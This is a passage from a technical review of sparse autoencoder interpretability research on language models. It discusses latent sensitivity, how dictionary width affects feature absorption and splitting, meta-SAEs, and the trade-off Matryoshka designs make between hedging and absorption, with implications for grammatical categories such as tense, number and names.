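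Since the probing tasks average over whole documents, they can easily miss a latent's gaps. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a way to look for gaps without labelled categories. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

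For Gemma Scope dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 at a million, so latents in the widest dictionaries failed to fire on about twice as many of the new texts. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Badly written texts therefore can't explain most of the failures.

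Splitting alone should not lower sensitivity. If a latent fires only on plurals in "-s", its example texts will contain only those plurals, and the new texts should too. The decline therefore suggests that latents in wider dictionaries have more unexpected gaps, as absorption would predict, and do not merely represent narrower categories.

These averages exclude 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. Tian and colleagues removed latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when they shortened the text around the word. The trend held when they controlled for how often latents fire, but the excluded latents might behave differently.

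Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka. This need not contradict Matryoshka's good absorption scores, because the letter test examines only the main latent for each letter, which is probably among the early, general ones. Sensitivity is averaged over all kinds of latents. In the standard Matryoshka version with 65,536 latents, 53% are in the last group, where the nested loss does not stop them from absorbing each other's content.

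SAEBench trained dictionaries of every width on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, an average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in a dictionary with 4,096 latents, but only about 305,000 times in one with 65,536. Some differences between widths could therefore come from undertrained latents.

Undertraining is unlikely to explain the rise in absorption, however. Karvonen and colleagues reported in the first release that absorption increases with training. If so, training the wide dictionaries for longer would raise their absorption further. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained for much longer, also show the same trend. The sparse probing results are harder to interpret, because a wide dictionary might gain more from extra training than a narrow one.

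### Why no single width is the right one

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, a sufficiently wide dictionary would contain all of them. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units *canonical*, meaning that the set is unique and complete and that its units cannot be broken down further. The novel latents they found suggest that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether the latents of wide dictionaries can be broken down, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first.

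A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents reconstructed the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, using about four latents for each. It split the direction of the "Einstein" latent into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time (chance is 20%). The components also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width to the meta-SAE, so many latents in the wide dictionary seem to be combinations of latents from a narrower one.

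Training for sparsity favours latents that represent combinations of categories, even when neither category contains the other. English pronouns, for example, vary by person (first, second, third) and by role (subject, object, possessive). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each person and one for each role, and activate two at a time. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time. This is sparser, but no single latent then marks the first person. Leask and colleagues make this argument with colours and shapes.

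There is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain latents that combine several components, but weaker evidence that these components are the model's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and one component of the latent for the Android operating system was Californian cities. The components in the published examples are topics and first letters, and none is a grammatical category such as proper noun. However, a few chosen examples can't show that grammatical components are rare.

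Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose one to suit the task. A dictionary that is good for finding rare names may be poor for finding plurals. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but its advice fits the other evidence on width.

### Matryoshka prefixes and Chanin's objection

Matryoshka dictionaries are meant to combine several widths, since their first group of latents has to reconstruct the input alone, as a narrow dictionary would. This should keep a broad category such as the plural in a single latent, because the first group has too few latents to give every plural noun its own.

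In a 36,864-latent dictionary trained by Bussmann and colleagues, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active on an average token. These early latents therefore fire far more often than the rest, as latents for broad grammatical categories would have to. The team also trained meta-SAEs on decoder directions. For the widest dictionaries, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK but only 42% for Matryoshka. This share grew with width for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka, which suggests that nesting limits feature composition as well as absorption.

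*Feature Hedging* objects that a narrow prefix has the same problem as any other narrow dictionary. In the single-latent example, if the first group contained only the noun latent, that latent would tilt 17 degrees towards the plural. The full dictionary's loss favors removing the tilt, since a later plural latent makes it unnecessary, but the first group's loss still favors keeping it. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka reduces absorption but increases hedging.

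One proposal is to balance hedging against absorption by adjusting the weight on the narrow reconstructions. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so at the right weight the two effects could cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, this worked almost perfectly when the narrow reconstruction had a quarter of the full one's weight.

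The weighting no longer worked perfectly when the specific features differed in frequency, occurring alongside the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. Even at the best weight the team could find, the general latent still hedged slightly with the most common feature and lost some instances of the rarest to absorption. Plural nouns vary far more in frequency, from "people" to "oxen", so one weight is unlikely to suit them all.

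Chanin and colleagues also trained balanced dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents and nested lengths of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The weight on each reconstruction was a fixed multiple of the weight on the next wider one. A multiple of 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, and a multiple of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka. A multiple of about 0.75 gives weights of roughly 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from narrowest to widest. With ten seeds per setting, this multiple beat both the BatchTopK and the standard Matryoshka dictionaries on sparse probing and feature splitting, and its absorption score was still good.

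This experiment also used one-latent probes for parts of speech, with Penn Treebank labels for determiners, prepositions, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns, possessive endings and the word "to". This makes it a rare comparison of designs on grammatical labels with the model, layer and width held constant. The team expected such general categories to be most affected by both faults, but they discuss the sparse probing results as a whole and draw no separate conclusion about grammar. Because the experiment used a single width, it can't show how grammatical latents change as a dictionary grows.

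### What this implies for tense, number and names

Existing measurements of the effects of width cover first letters, document topics and averages over a dictionary's latents. The closest to a grammatical measurement is the earlier example of a latent for female words that no longer covered two names in a wider dictionary. Any conclusions about tense, number and named entities are therefore inferences.

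Plural and past-tense words are common, so even a fairly narrow dictionary should contain a latent for each category. Widening the dictionary should first make these latents more precise, as hedging declines, and then lower their recall, as frequent words gain latents of their own. The best width for these categories is probably well below a million latents, but it can't be inferred from the first-letter results, because a word's first letter, unlike its tense, never depends on context.

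A latent for a particular named entity, such as one city or one politician, needs a wide dictionary, and rarer names need wider ones. A latent for a type of name, such as person names, is more like one for plural nouns, because the category is common but has a huge number of members. As the dictionary grows, the best-known names should get their own latents first, and the general latent may stop firing on them. In a very wide dictionary, the best single latent for person names might therefore fire mainly on names too rare to have their own.
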